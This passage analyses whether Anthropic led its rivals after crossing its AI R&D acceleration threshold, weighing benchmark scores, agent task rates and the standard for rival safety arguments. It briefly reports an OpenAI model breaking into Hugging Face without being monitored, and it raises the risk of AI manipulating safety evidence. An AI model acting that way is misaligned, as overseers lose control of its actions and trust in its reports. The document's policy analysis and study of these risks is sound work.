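There is much less public evidence about Anthropic's rivals. On general ability, Anthropic briefly appeared to be well ahead. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a record score of 174 on its index, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gap equaled about four months of progress.

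The gap lasted about a week. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Anthropic's. OpenAI must have been close to finishing that model while Fable 5.2 held the record, so the earlier gap reflected the companies' release dates as much as their abilities.

Even a precise tie would not show whether OpenAI had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold is based on a change of pace. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year without AI's help and a rival gained 14. If each were compared with its own past, Anthropic would cross at 20 points a year and the rival at 28, double their earlier rates. A rival gaining 25 points a year would not have crossed, although Anthropic would have at that pace. Anthropic does not say whether it would compare a rival with the rival's own past or with Anthropic's.

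The scores of released models can also hide an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steady acceleration appears only when METR's data on unreleased models are added. OpenAI could be speeding up in the same way without outsiders being able to tell. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that METR's tests of public models are also becoming less informative.

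In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Cotra's analysis of Anthropic gives a rough way to interpret these numbers. AI progress comes from using more computing power and finding better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the required increase in labor productivity is the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about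 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls.

If OpenAI's agents took over 46 percent of all research labor and people did the rest at their old speed, each researcher would get 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as much done. A tenfold gain would require the agents to take over 90 percent. By this reasoning, OpenAI was well short of doubling its progress in October.

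That is weak evidence, though. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, and the figure covers tasks of only one length. Agents may also speed up work they can't finish alone, or run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Anthropic has not published the same measure, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents would have done better.

OpenAI has also said that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after Anthropic's finding. If that means something like replacing its research staff, OpenAI did not expect to pass Anthropic's replacement test soon. But it could double its pace well before then. Anthropic expects to double its own pace with Mythos 5.2, even though that model is nowhere near replacing Anthropic's researchers.

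### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind provided the best public evidence that a major rival was behind, and later some evidence that it was not. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

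Neither progress at a steady pace nor a jump caused mainly by more computing power would meet Anthropic's threshold. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true if AI is contributing a great deal while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the total pace unchanged. Anthropic specifically excluded that case when it revised its threshold in July. Both could also be true if Google DeepMind's pace picked up after October. An interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but this one is more recent, and it makes it hard to call the evidence that Google DeepMind is behind "clear".

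### Whether Anthropic was in the lead

Anthropic could not show from public evidence that it held a lead in late 2026. The October figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that Anthropic was ahead in automating research, and it may well have been. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's best released model within days, and the internal models that would settle the question are secret. Anthropic would also need evidence about developers such as xAI, which has published no data on its models' ability to automate research.

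Anthropic may know more than it has published, perhaps from customers who use several companies' models. Its statements to investors give little sign that it believes it has a safe lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies tend to emphasize competition when warning investors about risks, so the filing is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of how close its rivals are.

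The answer also depends on what "soon" means. If it means a month, Anthropic might eventually be able to make a case that it leads most developers. If it means a year, Anthropic would have to rule out another doubling in the success of OpenAI's agents, which might happen in that time at the recent rate of improvement.

### Whether rivals can make strong safety arguments

Anthropic may have to delay under its other commitment if any competitor has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and all such competitors can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

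Anthropic sets a very high standard for this argument. A developer should show that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Malicious insiders must not be able to cause one in these ways either, and Anthropic includes a company's chief executive among the people whose access needs limits. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Since AI may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, the developer must consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

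No public evidence comes close to showing that OpenAI or Google DeepMind can do this. The Future of Life Institute gave each of them only a C+ for risk assessment, though that grade predates Anthropic's finding. OpenAI also failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to believe that OpenAI has a strong argument about what its models might do on their own.

So this commitment probably did not apply either.

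The two commitments can leave Anthropic free to continue even when it probably should delay under one of them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some rival is close to the threshold and, if so, a 20 percent chance that all such rivals are safe. Then there is a 40 percent chance that Anthropic is in the lead and a 12 percent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that it has close rivals who are all safe. This makes a 52 percent chance that the conditions for one commitment or the other are true. But Anthropic doesn't have strong evidence for either, so it has no duty to delay.

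### What Anthropic says follows

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would report further. It did not say whether it considered itself in the lead.

Anthropic's policy lists steps it plans to take at this threshold whatever its competitors do, though none of them requires it to slow down. It plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to try to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its public bounty programs combined. It plans to report on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

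On November 30 Anthropic announced the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported. The pause did restrain Anthropic, but it does not show that the company thought the "in the lead" scenario applied. Anthropic has said it may pause in other circumstances. Its commitment for that scenario also covers development as well as deployment, and an unreleased model can still speed up Anthropic's research.

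Critics want more of the evidence released. Zinner argues that readers haven't seen enough of the forecasts to assess the determination, since METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena to Anthropic alone would help show whether it had crossed its threshold, but Congress would need the same records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to tell whether Anthropic was in the lead.

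The most useful record might simply be each model's score on a common index and the date on which most of the company's employees got access to it. METR used that date for Anthropic's unreleased models, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. If rivals gave an evaluator these records, the evaluator could estimate how far behind each company was and whether its pace had changed. If OpenAI's best internal model were eight months behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's pace had barely risen, for example, Anthropic would have a serious case that it led OpenAI. However, the uncertainty in METR's own estimates suggests that a small change of pace would be hard to detect.

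Some evidence would show that Anthropic did not hold a lead, even without access to a competitor's systems. If OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached its Critical threshold for AI research, Anthropic could no longer claim to be the only company at that level. It would then have to ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough for the other commitment to apply.
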